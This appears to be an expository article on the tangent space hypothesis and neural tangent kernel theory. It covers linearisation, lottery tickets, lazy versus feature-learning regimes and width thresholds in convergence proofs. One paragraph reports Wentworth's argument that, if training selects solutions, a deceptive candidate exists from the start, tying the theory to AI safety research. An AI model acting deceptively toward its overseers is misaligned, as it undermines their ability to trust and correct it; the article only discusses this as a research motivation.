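# The tangent space hypothesis in neural network training and whether it makes learned solutions predictable

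## What the tangent space hypothesis says

The tangent space hypothesis is the claim that training moves a large neural network's parameters so little that the network stays close to a linear approximation around its random starting point. If this is right, the starting point determines which functions training can reach, and a formula can predict which of them it will find. The mathematics dates from work on very wide networks in 2018 and 2019. The hypothesis in its present form comes from a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

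A neural network is a function f(x, θ) of an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and parameters θ, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine the network's output for each input. Before training, software draws the parameters at random, and a number called the random seed fixes the draw. The function the network computes with these starting parameters is its initial function, which is normally useless for the task. Training uses a set of example inputs with desired outputs and a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, such as the sum of the squared differences. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the direction in parameter space that reduces the loss fastest and takes a small step that way. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the direction from a few examples at a time.

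In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher can record every weight and gradient, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. Each training step changes the network, which then determines the next step.

Linearisation removes that feedback. Write θ₀ for the initial parameters and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. For small changes,

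f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·Δθ

where ∇f(x, θ₀) is the list of the output's rates of change on input x, one for each parameter. The right-hand side is the linearisation of the network. It is linear in the parameter change, but x still passes through the whole network, so the linearisation can be as curved a function of its input as the network is. Now let Δθ take every possible value. The resulting set of functions is the parameter tangent space. Like the tangent line to a curve, it extends indefinitely, although it approximates the network well only near the point of contact.

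For example, suppose a toy network with one parameter computes f(x, θ) = θx + θ²x². If training starts at θ₀ = 1, the initial function is x + x². The derivative with respect to θ is x + 2θx², which equals x + 2x² at the start. The linearisation is therefore x + x² + Δθ(x + 2x²), and the tangent space contains one such function for each value of Δθ.

How well the linearisation predicts the trained network depends on how far training moves the parameters. Take the network f(x) = θx + θ²x², initialised at θ = 1, and suppose the only training example asks for the output 2.31 at x = 1. Gradient descent on the network reaches θ = 1.1, which solves θ + θ² = 2.31. For the linearisation, the equation is 2 + 3Δθ = 2.31, which gives Δθ ≈ 0.103. At x = −1, the trained network outputs 0.11 and the linearisation about 0.103. If the target is 12 instead, gradient descent ends at θ = 3, and the linearised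 equation gives Δθ ≈ 3.33. Both fit the training example perfectly, but at x = −1 the network outputs 6 and the linearisation about 3.33. The function the network has learned, 3x + 9x², is not in the tangent space, because matching the 3x term takes Δθ = 2, which makes the other term 5x².

### From lottery tickets to tangent spaces

John Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed the tangent space as a replacement for an older picture of training, which came from an experiment on pruning, the removal of weights from a network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network, removed the weights that ended up smallest, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained this sparse subnetwork on its own. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation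 loss 38% sooner than the full network, and one with 3.6% still matched the full network's performance. The particular initial values mattered, because the same sparse structure learned more slowly when given new random weights, and its accuracy began to fall after only a little pruning.

The lottery ticket hypothesis says that a randomly initialised dense network contains a subnetwork that, when trained on its own, matches the full network's accuracy in at most as many steps. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket. The original paper also conjectured that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, but stated that this was untested. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) later narrowed the hypothesis, finding that in large image classifiers the subnetworks match the full network's accuracy only if their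 weights are reset to their values from early in training, rather than to their initial values.

Wentworth set out to update a stronger version than either. He took it from a paraphrase by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which the random network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and training reinforces that subnetwork while damping the rest. Flint (2021) noted in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a winning ticket is efficiently trainable, which is a much weaker property than being already trained.

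Wentworth doubted that a random network contains anything that recognises dogs. He argued that the number of possible circuits grows faster than exponentially with their size, so no network could be large enough to have a neuron matching most of them, and that dog detectors are not special enough to be an exception. Very small circuits, such as edge detectors, might well appear by chance.

Commenters objected that people had found useful subnetworks inside untrained networks by choosing which weights to delete. Flint describes one such result, in which deletion alone reduced the error on handwritten digits to 20%, compared with 90% for guessing and 12% for a plain linear classifier. Theorems also show that pruning a random network twice as deep as a target network, and only a logarithmic factor wider, can approximate the target. Wentworth replied that the deletion is what creates the useful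 circuit. Before deletion, the circuit that would recognize dogs is tangled up with everything else, none of its neurons responds to dogs, and nothing would lead gradient descent to strengthen it. A thought experiment from the same discussion illustrates this. If every pair of nodes in a network had many connections, with weights of every power of two, deletion could produce any circuit, yet it would be odd to say that the network contained anything useful beforehand.

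That rules out pruning, but another commenter asked why the dog detector had to be a single neuron. If some weighted sum of neurons responded to dogs, gradient descent could easily find it. Wentworth answered that the criterion should be whether the tangent space contains a dog detector at the start of training. This means that some weighted sum of the output's rates of change, taken over all the parameters in all the layers, must already behave as a dog detector. This is a much weaker requirement than a dog neuron, and a large network has an enormous number of such sums available.

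On this account, the tickets are functions in the tangent space, one for each value of Δθ, rather than subnetworks. Training discards the tickets that fail to match the data and ends with one that does. In a reply to Flint, Wentworth said that the feature he wanted to keep from the lottery picture was that training selects a solution rather than constructing one. His model of pure selection was Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that starts with every possible computer program and gives more weight to those that predict the data. He contrasted this with biological evolution, which took a long time to build up anything resembling an agent. He thought the distinction mattered for AI safety because, under selection, any unwanted candidate, including a deceptive one, is present from the start.

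The word "selection" can suggest that the solution already existed before training, which the mathematics does not support. Fitting a straight line to a scatter of points also selects one line from the set of all lines, but this does not mean the line was there in advance. One commenter made a similar complaint, comparing the idea to a sculptor's claim that the statue is already inside the stone. The hypothesis does add the restriction that training cannot leave a set that the random draw has fixed, just as the linearised toy network could never reach 3x + 9x².

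The hypothesis allows training to take many steps of gradient descent. A commenter imagined one example that should map to −1 and a hundred copies of another that should map to +1. The initial gradient points overwhelmingly towards fitting the hundred copies, so no single step along it can fit both examples. Wentworth agreed about the gradient but denied that it was an objection. Training on the linearisation means solving a set of linear equations, with one equation for each example and one unknown for each parameter. Gradient descent needs many steps to solve them, while Newton's method, which also uses information about curvature, needs one. The total change in the parameters, Δθ, can point in any direction.

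### The argument for predictability

Wentworth did not himself conclude that one could compute the learned function. He thought that SGD picks more or less at random among the tickets that fit, and he marked the post as a view he would not bet on against someone likely to understand the subject. The stronger conclusion needs a result from Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. With that added, the argument has three premises, in which "width" means the number of units in a hidden layer:

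1. Wide networks stay near their linearisation throughout training.
2. The linearised problem has a solution that one can compute in advance.
3. Realistic networks are in this regime.

Therefore the solutions that realistic networks learn are predictable.

The logic is sound enough, and the first two premises can largely be proved. Lee and colleagues showed that, for learning rates below a threshold, the gap between a network's training path and that of its linearisation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. For squared-error loss, they also gave a formula for the linearised network's output on any input at any point in training, using only the training data and the untrained network's outputs and gradients. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, has since given a computer-checked proof that sufficiently wide two-layer networks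 train in this way. Premise 1 does need a qualification, because whether even an infinitely wide network behaves linearly depends on how the scale of its initial weights and its learning rate relate to its width (*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026).

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the argument depends on it. Zhu's theorem gives it little support, because the theorem's conditions require more than 10¹⁵ neurons even with only 16 training examples. That width is sufficient for the proof, but the behaviour may appear in narrower networks, so the requirement does not refute the premise. Lee and colleagues reported excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearisations. Seven years later, Simon and colleagues call linearised networks unrealistic in a few critical ways, mainly because their internal representations do not adapt to the task.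 They also cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, is nearly linear for language models. The premise may therefore be false for training from scratch but roughly true for some later training.

### What "predictable" can mean

The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could be about the exact function learned from a known seed, the distribution of functions over seeds, the average test error, or the behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

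Predicting the exact function means using the initial parameters and the data to work out what the trained network will output on every input. Repeating the training run with the same seed, data order and arithmetic does this trivially, because it produces the same network. The claim that the function is predictable is interesting only if a calculation can replace the training run, as Lee and colleagues' formula does for the linearised network.

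Even without knowing the seed, one can study how the learned functions vary across seeds. Lee and colleagues found that, in the limit of infinite width, the trained network's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance can be calculated. For real language models, the evidence comes from repeated training runs rather than a formula. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine seeds to the existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of fifty runs. Training proceeded similarly across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next word. The models first converged sharply and then diverged, and only the larger ones slowly converged again later in training.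 Regularities like these make a new run more predictable, but they do not depend on the tangent space hypothesis being true.

Average test error is the expected error on fresh inputs from the same source as the training data, and theorists have become good at predicting it. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, studied kernel regression, which fits data with a weighted sum of functions centred on the training inputs. Linearised training takes this form under squared-error loss. Using only the covariance of the data and a breakdown of the target function into polynomials, they predicted how test error on real image datasets falls as the number of examples grows. However, two functions with the same average error can disagree on many individual inputs.

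Models that fit the same training data can disagree most where that data gives no guidance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) examined production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Versions of a system that did equally well on held-out data, and differed only in choices as arbitrary as the random seed, performed differently on tests designed to probe their behaviour in use. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a starker example, using models that classify strings of brackets. The training data fits both the rule that brackets must nest properly and the rule that there must be as many opening as closing brackets. The string ")(" satisfies only the second rule. On test strings of this kind, a model that has learned nesting scores 100% and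 a model that has learned counting scores 0%.

An exact prediction of the learned function would settle such cases because it covers every input, but an approximate one might not. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) summarises how close a network stays to its linearisation by averaging the gap over inputs from the data distribution. This average can be small even if the network departs from its linearisation on inputs that the distribution rarely or never produces.

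## Why a very wide network can stay close to its linearisation

The first premise of the argument is that wide networks stay near their linearisation throughout training. The reason is that the output of a wide network is a sum of very many small contributions, and training can change the sum by a useful amount while hardly changing any one of them. A network with a single hidden layer is enough to show how this works. (Papers call it a two-layer network, because they count the output layer.)

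Let the hidden layer have width n:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

Hidden unit j takes a weighted sum of the input using its weights wⱼ, applies a fixed curved activation function σ, and adds the result to the output with weight aⱼ. All the weights start as independent random numbers whose typical size does not depend on n.

The factor 1/√n also keeps the initial output at order 1. The n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically of size √n rather than n. In *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) write the factor as α/n, where α is an adjustable scale, and show that the weights move by amounts proportional to 1/α. A larger α therefore makes the linearisation more accurate, but if α grows faster than √n, the initial output grows with the width.

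### The tangent kernel and the error equation

Suppose there are m training examples, with inputs x₁, …, xₘ and targets y₁, …, yₘ. Write rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the parameters θ follow a smooth path, known as gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. As the parameters move, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

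df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. Applying the equation to the training inputs themselves, and arranging the values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) in an m × m matrix, gives an equation for the errors:

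dr/dt = −K r

This derivation is exact and applies at any width. However, Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives three reasons why K looks intractable: it is a sum over every parameter in the network, it changes as the parameters change, and it depends on their random initial values.

If K were constant, the error along each of its m eigenvectors would shrink as e^(−λt), independently of the others, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue would take longest to shrink. If that eigenvalue were zero, training would never reduce that part of the error. This happens, for instance, when two examples have the same input but different targets.

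The linearisation has a constant K because its gradient with respect to the parameters is the same everywhere. So the first premise depends on how far the real network's K drifts during training.

### How the sizes depend on the width

For the two-layer network, the rate of change of the output with respect to aⱼ is σ(wⱼ·x)/√n, and with respect to wⱼ it is aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x/√n, where σ′ is the slope of σ. Each of these is of order 1/√n. There are order n of them, so the sum of their squares is of order 1, and so is the length of the gradient. Multiplying the gradients for two inputs gives the kernel:

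K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′) x·x′]

At the start of training, the kernel is an average over n independent random units. By the law of large numbers, it approaches a fixed value as n grows, and kernels from two different seeds differ only by order 1/√n. But the initial function still depends on the seed, even when n is large.

The second derivative describes how the gradient changes when the weights move. Moving the weights of unit j changes only that unit's entries in the gradient, so the matrix of second derivatives splits into n separate blocks, with entries of order 1/√n. A step of length 1 in parameter space therefore changes the gradient by order 1/√n at most. Much the same is true of deeper networks with smooth activation functions and a linear last layer. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) restates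 a lemma by Liu and colleagues showing that, within any fixed distance of the starting point, the gradient stays bounded and the second derivative is at most of order 1/√n, up to a power of log n.

Fitting the data means changing the output by order 1. Since the gradient has length of order 1, a step of length of order 1 is enough. This step is spread over order n weights, so each weight moves by order 1/√n. Each weight's component of the gradient is also of order 1/√n, so its movement changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, and n such changes add up to order 1. They add up because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, whereas the random contributions at the start mostly cancelled.

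The linearisation's error is roughly half the second derivative times the square of the distance moved, and this product is of order 1/√n. The hidden units behave like the weights. Jacot and colleagues found that each unit's activity changes by order 1/√n during training, but the units' collective effect on the output does not vanish. They call this somewhat counterintuitive, because people usually think hidden layers are there to learn good representations of the data.

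### A network small enough to solve exactly

A simple case makes these sizes concrete. Let σ be the identity and let each wⱼ be a single number, so that on the input 1 the network computes

f = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ

Suppose every weight starts at +1 or −1, and aⱼ and wⱼ have the same sign in exactly half of the units, so the initial output is 0. The only training example has input 1 and target output 1.

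The kernel is now the single number K = (1/n) Σⱼ (aⱼ² + wⱼ²), which equals 2 at the start. Under gradient flow aⱼ changes at the rate −r wⱼ/√n and wⱼ at the rate −r aⱼ/√n. It follows that dK/dt = −4rf/n, while the error equation gives df/dt = −K r. Dividing one by the other leaves K dK = (4/n) f df, and integrating from the starting values gives

K² = 4 + 4f²/n

Training ends at f = 1, with these results:

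| Width n | Change in each weight | Total distance moved | Final K | Change in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21–27% | 0.69 | 2.236 | 12% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.71 | 2.010 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.71 | 2.0001 | 0.005% |

The total distance the weights move is almost the same at every width, but in a wider network it is spread over more weights. Both aⱼ and wⱼ grow slightly in magnitude in units where they have the same sign, and shrink in the others.

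K changes here by a fraction of about 1/(2n), much less than the general estimate of 1/√n. That estimate allows for the worst case, in which the changes in all the units change K in the same direction, but in this network they largely cancel. Something similar seems to happen in ordinary networks, since Lee and colleagues measured a kernel change closer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

The width needed also depends on the target. For a target y and width n, the final kernel K satisfies K² = 4 + 4y²/n, so if a network of width 100 has a target of 10 instead of 1, its kernel grows by 41% during training.

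The example tests only whether the kernel stays constant. The network's output on any other input x is x times its output on 1, and the same is true of its linearisation, so the two end up as the same function however much K changes. But K rises, so the real network fits the target sooner than its linearisation does. Jacot and colleagues noticed the same effect in their experiments, where the kernel grew during training, much less at width 10,000 than at width 500, and narrower networks seemed to converge faster.

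### The circular step in the proof

The estimate for general networks assumed part of its own conclusion. A step of order 1 is enough to fit the data if the gradients stay roughly as they were. If the kernel shrank on the way, the parameters might have to travel much further, and the further they travel, the more the kernel can change. A proof has to deal with three facts that depend on one another:

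- While the parameters stay near their starting point, the kernel hardly changes.
- While the kernel hardly changes, the errors decay exponentially.
- While the errors decay exponentially, the parameters stay near their starting point, because their speed is proportional to the error.

A first-exit argument resolves this difficulty. It supposes that the parameters leave a certain ball around their starting point and considers the first moment they reach its surface. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix and |r(0)| the length of the initial error vector. Let G be an upper bound on the size of the matrix of gradients for all m examples, and let c/√n be an upper bound on how much that matrix changes per unit of distance in parameter space.

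1. Take a ball of radius R = 2G|r(0)|/λ around the starting point. Anywhere inside it, the kernel matrix differs from its initial value by at most 2G × (c/√n) × R. If n is large enough, this is less than λ/2, so every eigenvalue stays above λ/2.
2. Suppose that the parameters reach the surface of the ball for the first time at time T. Until then they are inside it, so the error is at most |r(0)|e^(−λt/2).
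3. The parameters move at a speed of at most G times the error. Adding this up from the start to time T gives a distance strictly less than 2G|r(0)|/λ, which is R.
4. The parameters are therefore still inside the ball at time T, which contradicts the supposition. They never reach the surface, and the errors decay exponentially for ever.

The width enters only in step 1, where the condition is n > 64c²G⁴|r(0)|²/λ⁴. The required width is large mainly because of the λ⁴ in the denominator. A data set with two nearly identical inputs has a small λ, and halving λ multiplies the required width by 16.

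It remains to show that a nearly constant kernel keeps the network's outputs near those of the linearisation. Let K₀ be the initial kernel matrix and e the difference between the errors of the linearisation and those of the network. Subtracting one error equation from the other gives

de/dt = −K₀e + (K − K₀)r

The first term on the right shrinks the difference, and the second can increase it. Because K − K₀ stays of order 1/√n and r decays exponentially, the second term contributes at most order 1/√n in total, however long training lasts. A similar calculation applies to inputs outside the training set.

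### The theorems of 2018 and 2019

Jacot and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks of any depth with a smooth activation function, the initial kernel converges to a fixed limit as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters. They also proved that, in the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant during training up to any fixed time. This holds for squared error and for any other loss if the size of its gradient with respect to the outputs, added up over training, stays bounded. Finally, they showed that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix is positive whenever the inputs are distinct points on a sphere and the activation function is not a polynomial, so the condition λ > 0 is often easy to meet.

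Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, which doesn't match any real network, and it leaves open how wide a particular network has to be. Lee and colleagues let all the hidden layers grow together and gave rates that hold throughout training. With probability arbitrarily close to 1, the change in the kernel and the gap between the network and its linearisation are both at most of order 1/√n, while the total distance the parameters move stays of order 1. They use the same first-exit argument for gradient flow and a step-by-step version of it for ordinary gradient descent.

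The threshold for the learning rate in ordinary gradient descent is 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix. One step with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If η is too large, this factor falls below −1 for the largest eigenvalue, and the error along that eigenvector grows. The theorem also assumes that the slope of the activation function changes gradually. Strictly speaking, this excludes ReLU, max(0, z), which has a corner at zero.

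Lee and colleagues' guarantee applies to one test input at a time. Plenk and colleagues have since bounded the gap for all inputs in a bounded region at once, again by order 1/√n up to a power of log n. This rules out large gaps even on rare inputs, which a small average gap would not. Their result covers squared error, while the usual classification loss needs extra conditions.

All of these theorems fix the training set and then let the width grow. The constants that multiply 1/√n depend on the number of examples, so a network wide enough to stay close to its linearisation when trained on a hundred examples may not be wide enough for a million.

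### A computer-checked proof and the widths it needs

How large those constants can be is clear from the computer-checked proof by Zhu, which is written in a language called Lean and runs to about 76,600 lines. The assumptions are:

- The network has two layers and 1/√n scaling, and trains by gradient flow on squared error. The biases, which are constants added inside each unit, stay fixed.
- The activation function and its slope are bounded, and the slope changes gradually. Zhu verified this for tanh, an S-shaped function. ReLU does not qualify.
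- The units start in pairs with identical input weights and output weights of +1 and −1, so the initial output is exactly zero on every input.
- The expected kernel matrix at initialisation has a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ₀ > 0 on the training inputs.
- The width exceeds two explicit thresholds.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw, gradient flow has exactly one solution and the errors satisfy

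|r(t)|² ≤ |y|² e^(−λ₀t/2)

where y is the vector of targets. The rate is a quarter of the 2λ₀ that a kernel fixed at its expected value would guarantee. The proof allows the random draw to cost half of the smallest eigenvalue and the drift of the kernel to cost half of what is left.

To formalise the proof, Zhu had to deal with the circular step explicitly. The version submitted for review still assumed the limit on each unit's movement, but the final version derives it with a first-exit argument.

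Zhu also points out that the second derivative shrinks with width only under the usual Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the largest change in any single unit, the second derivative grows like √n, because a step of size 1 can then move every unit at once. Zhu concludes that this measure cannot give the expected 1/√n error for the linearisation. That is right if the movement is limited only to order 1, as Zhu assumes at that point. But the main theorem limits each unit's movement to order 1/√n, which gives an error of order √n × (1/√n)² = 1/√n.

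The first of the two width thresholds ensures that the initial kernel is close to its expected value, a property called concentration. For 16 random inputs in eight dimensions and a 99% probability of success, this threshold is about 2 × 10⁸ units. The second threshold limits how far the kernel drifts during training. It is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ units, which is where the 10¹⁵ figure comes from. With nine trainable weights per unit, a network that wide uses more than 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters to fit 16 numbers. Halverson says the strongest current networks have trillions of parameters, which is thousands of times fewer.

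For tanh, with inputs of length 1 and targets of size 1, Zhu's drift condition is roughly n > 450,000 × m⁴/λ₀⁴, where n is the width and m is the number of examples. With 16 examples, m⁴ is about 65,000. Zhu estimated λ₀ numerically at 0.048 to 0.066 for such inputs, and at λ₀ = 0.05, dividing by λ₀⁴ multiplies the required width by another 160,000.

These widths are sufficient rather than necessary because each step of the proof replaces a quantity with its largest possible value, and the slack multiplies from one step to the next. Zhu tightened one such step, the estimate of how much the initial kernel varies from unit to unit. For a kernel accuracy of 0.3 with 16 examples, this reduced the width sufficient to guarantee concentration from about 400,000 to between 7,500 and 11,200. The main theorem does not yet use this improvement, which would not change the drift threshold.

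The first-exit argument is also conservative for the product network. It guarantees exponential decay only at widths of a few dozen units or more, but in the exact solution K never falls below 2 at any width, so the error always decays at least as fast as e^(−2t).

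## Why width alone does not settle the matter

The theorems of 2018 and 2019 apply as width grows and other choices stay fixed: the factor 1/√n in front of the output, the number of layers, a small learning rate and, for the strongest results, squared-error loss. Changing the output factor can keep a network with a single parameter near its linearisation, or stop an infinitely wide network from staying near its own.

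### Output scale

Lazy training is training in which the tangent kernel stays almost constant, so the linearisation remains accurate. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that its cause is the scale of the output rather than the number of parameters. They compared two effects of one small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the gradient of the output. Training is lazy if the first is much larger than the second. For squared error, a sufficient condition is that

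κ = |f₀ − y| × |∇²f| / |∇f|²

is much less than 1. Here f₀ is the initial output, y is the target, and ∇f and ∇²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Multiplying the output by α multiplies |∇²f| by α and |∇f|² by α², so κ falls as 1/α, provided that f₀ does not grow as well. Subtracting the initial function from the output guarantees this. For any smooth model treated in this way, the gap from the linearisation over a fixed training time is at most of order 1/α.

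The toy network f(x) = θx + θ²x² shows that a network with only one parameter can stay close to its linearisation. When trained to a target of 12, the network gave 6 at x = −1, while its linearisation gave 3.33. Suppose we instead train 100 times the change in the output since the start, with a target of 10, which is the same increase. Now θ only has to move from 1 to 1.033, rather than to 3. At x = −1 the rescaled network gives 3.41, and its linearisation still gives 3.33.

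For a two-layer network whose output is α times a sum over n units, Chizat and colleagues bounded the average κ by a constant times (1/√n + 1/(nα)). If α = 1/√n, both terms vanish as n grows. If α = 1/n, the second term stays at 1, so the bound does not show that the average κ becomes small.

Test accuracy also fell, then levelled off, as the scale α rose from 1 to 10⁷ in VGG-11, an image classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime, and a widened ResNet, another image classifier, reached 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps probably overstate the limits of the tangent space. The lazy networks fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images, despite having more than enough parameters to fit them all, because some eigenvalues of their kernels were so small that training was very slow.

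Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied scale and width separately. They took networks of width n with the usual 1/√n factor, subtracted the initial function and multiplied the difference by α, which they varied over 11 orders of magnitude. Most of their networks had three hidden layers and learned to sort 10,000 pictures of clothes into two groups. The kernel's relative change during training followed a different curve for each width when plotted against α, but the curves coincided when plotted against α√n. The curves for test error also coincided against α√n after rescaling. The boundary between lazy training and feature learning therefore lies at a value of α proportional to 1/√n. Widening the network makes it lazier if α is fixed, but does not move it relative to the boundary if α shrinks as 1/√n.

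Fully connected networks mostly had lower test error in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks did better on CIFAR-10 when their tangent kernels changed during training. In both regimes, the variance of the learned outputs across random seeds fell in inverse proportion to width, so wider networks gave more repeatable results even outside the lazy regime.

### The product network with a factor of 1/n

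The product network from the previous section can be solved exactly at the other scale too. Replace 1/√n by 1/n, so that on the input 1 the network computes

f = (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ

The starting weights and the target are the same as before. The smaller factor makes every gradient smaller, so multiply the learning rate by n to compensate. Under gradient flow aⱼ then changes at the rate −r wⱼ and wⱼ at the rate −r aⱼ, where r is the error. Let K be the kernel multiplied by this learning rate, which is (1/n) Σⱼ (aⱼ² + wⱼ²) and starts at 2. The equations become

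df/dt = −K r and dK/dt = −4 r f

Dividing one by the other and integrating gives

K² = 4 + 4f²

By the time training ends at f = 1, K has risen by about 41%, from 2 to 2.83, whether the network has four units or a billion. Weights in units with matching signs grow by 55%, and those in the other units shrink by 36%. The weights move a total distance of 0.66√n, whereas with the 1/√n factor they moved about 0.7 at every width.

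With the same weights, the 1/√n network outputs √n times as much as the 1/n network. Training the 1/n network to output 1 is therefore like training the 1/√n network to output √n, which is why the same 41% appeared earlier at width 100 with a target of 10. More generally, if the factor is α/√n and the learning rate is divided by α², the solution is K² = 4 + 4f²/(α²n). It depends on scale and width only through α√n, the combination that Geiger and colleagues found.

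The 1/n scaling leads to the mean-field limit. The output is an average over the units, and each unit responds to the others only through that average. In a very wide network it is therefore enough to follow the distribution of the units' weights, which obeys a differential equation. In the product network this distribution consists of four clusters. The units at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) move outwards to ±(1.55, 1.55), and those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) move inwards to ±(0.64, −0.64). A formula can still predict the outcome, but it is a different formula from the one the linearisation gives.

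### Two kinds of infinite-width limit

A parametrisation is a rule for how the initial weights, output scale and learning rates depend on the width n. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies a broad family of these rules for fully connected networks of any depth. Each layer's weight matrix is n⁻ᵃ times a matrix of trainable numbers with initial values of typical size n⁻ᵇ, and the learning rate is proportional to n⁻ᶜ. The exponents a and b can differ between layers.

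Some of these rules are useless at large width, either because the activities or outputs grow without bound or because the function never changes. Yang and Hu proved that every other rule in the family has either a kernel limit, in which a fixed kernel determines how each training step changes the function, or a feature-learning limit, in which the activities in the last hidden layer change by order 1. They showed that those activities change by order n⁻ʳ, where r can be computed from a, b and c. The limit is a feature-learning one if r is zero and a kernel one if r is positive. The parametrisation used in the theorems of 2018 and 2019 has r = 1/2, so its limit is a kernel limit.

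The result had to be proved, since one could imagine a limit in which the function followed a second-order approximation around the starting point. Yang and Hu showed that no rule in the family produces such a limit. They also proved that the initial function must be zero in any feature-learning limit. This happens in the 1/n product network if its signs are drawn at random, because the average of n random signs is of order 1/√n, which goes to zero as n grows.

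This sharp division exists only at infinite width. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes a continuous scale of "richness" between the two extremes and shows that behaviour changes smoothly along it at finite widths. For example, a rule with r = 0.1 has a kernel limit, but n⁻ʳ is still about 0.4 at width 10,000.

The same network can belong to a sequence that becomes lazy as it widens and to one that never does. At width n = 1,024, for example, an output factor of 1/32 fits both the scaling 1/√n, which gives the first sequence, and 32/n, which gives the second. Finding out how close the network is to its linearisation therefore requires calculating or measuring how much its kernel changes.

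Yang and Hu picked out the maximal update parametrisation (μP) from the feature-learning rules. It lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. In deeper networks trained by SGD, μP starts the output weights at a typical size of 1/n instead of 1/√n, multiplies the first layer's learning rate by n, and divides the last layer's by n.

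The classification applies to networks with smooth activation functions, trained for a number of SGD steps that stays fixed as the width grows. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends it to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. The division still holds, but the counterpart of the kernel limit is nonlinear in the errors, so the kernel regression formula would not apply even in the lazy regime.

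### The parametrisations of large models

According to Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, the standard parametrisation is the dominant practice for large vision and language models. Initial weights have a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to their layer, and engineers tune a single learning rate at each model size. Yang and Hu had shown that, under SGD, this scheme is stable only if the learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the network's width, and that it then has a kernel limit. On its own, this result supports premise 1 for the networks people use. But Haas and colleagues point out that the best learning rates in practice fall more slowly, commonly as about 1/√n, where the earlier theory predicts instability. Their explanation involves the loss, which is discussed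 at the end of this section.

The main alternatives are μP and its extensions, which engineers use to tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. The 2026 review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* recommends a recipe for scaling width and depth together, based on a parametrisation called CompleteP. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, introduced CompleteP for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer passes a vector h through L blocks, each of which adds a correction to it:

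h → h + L⁻ᵃ F(h)

The exponent a, which has nothing to do with Yang and Hu's, lies between 1/2 and 1, and CompleteP sets it to 1.

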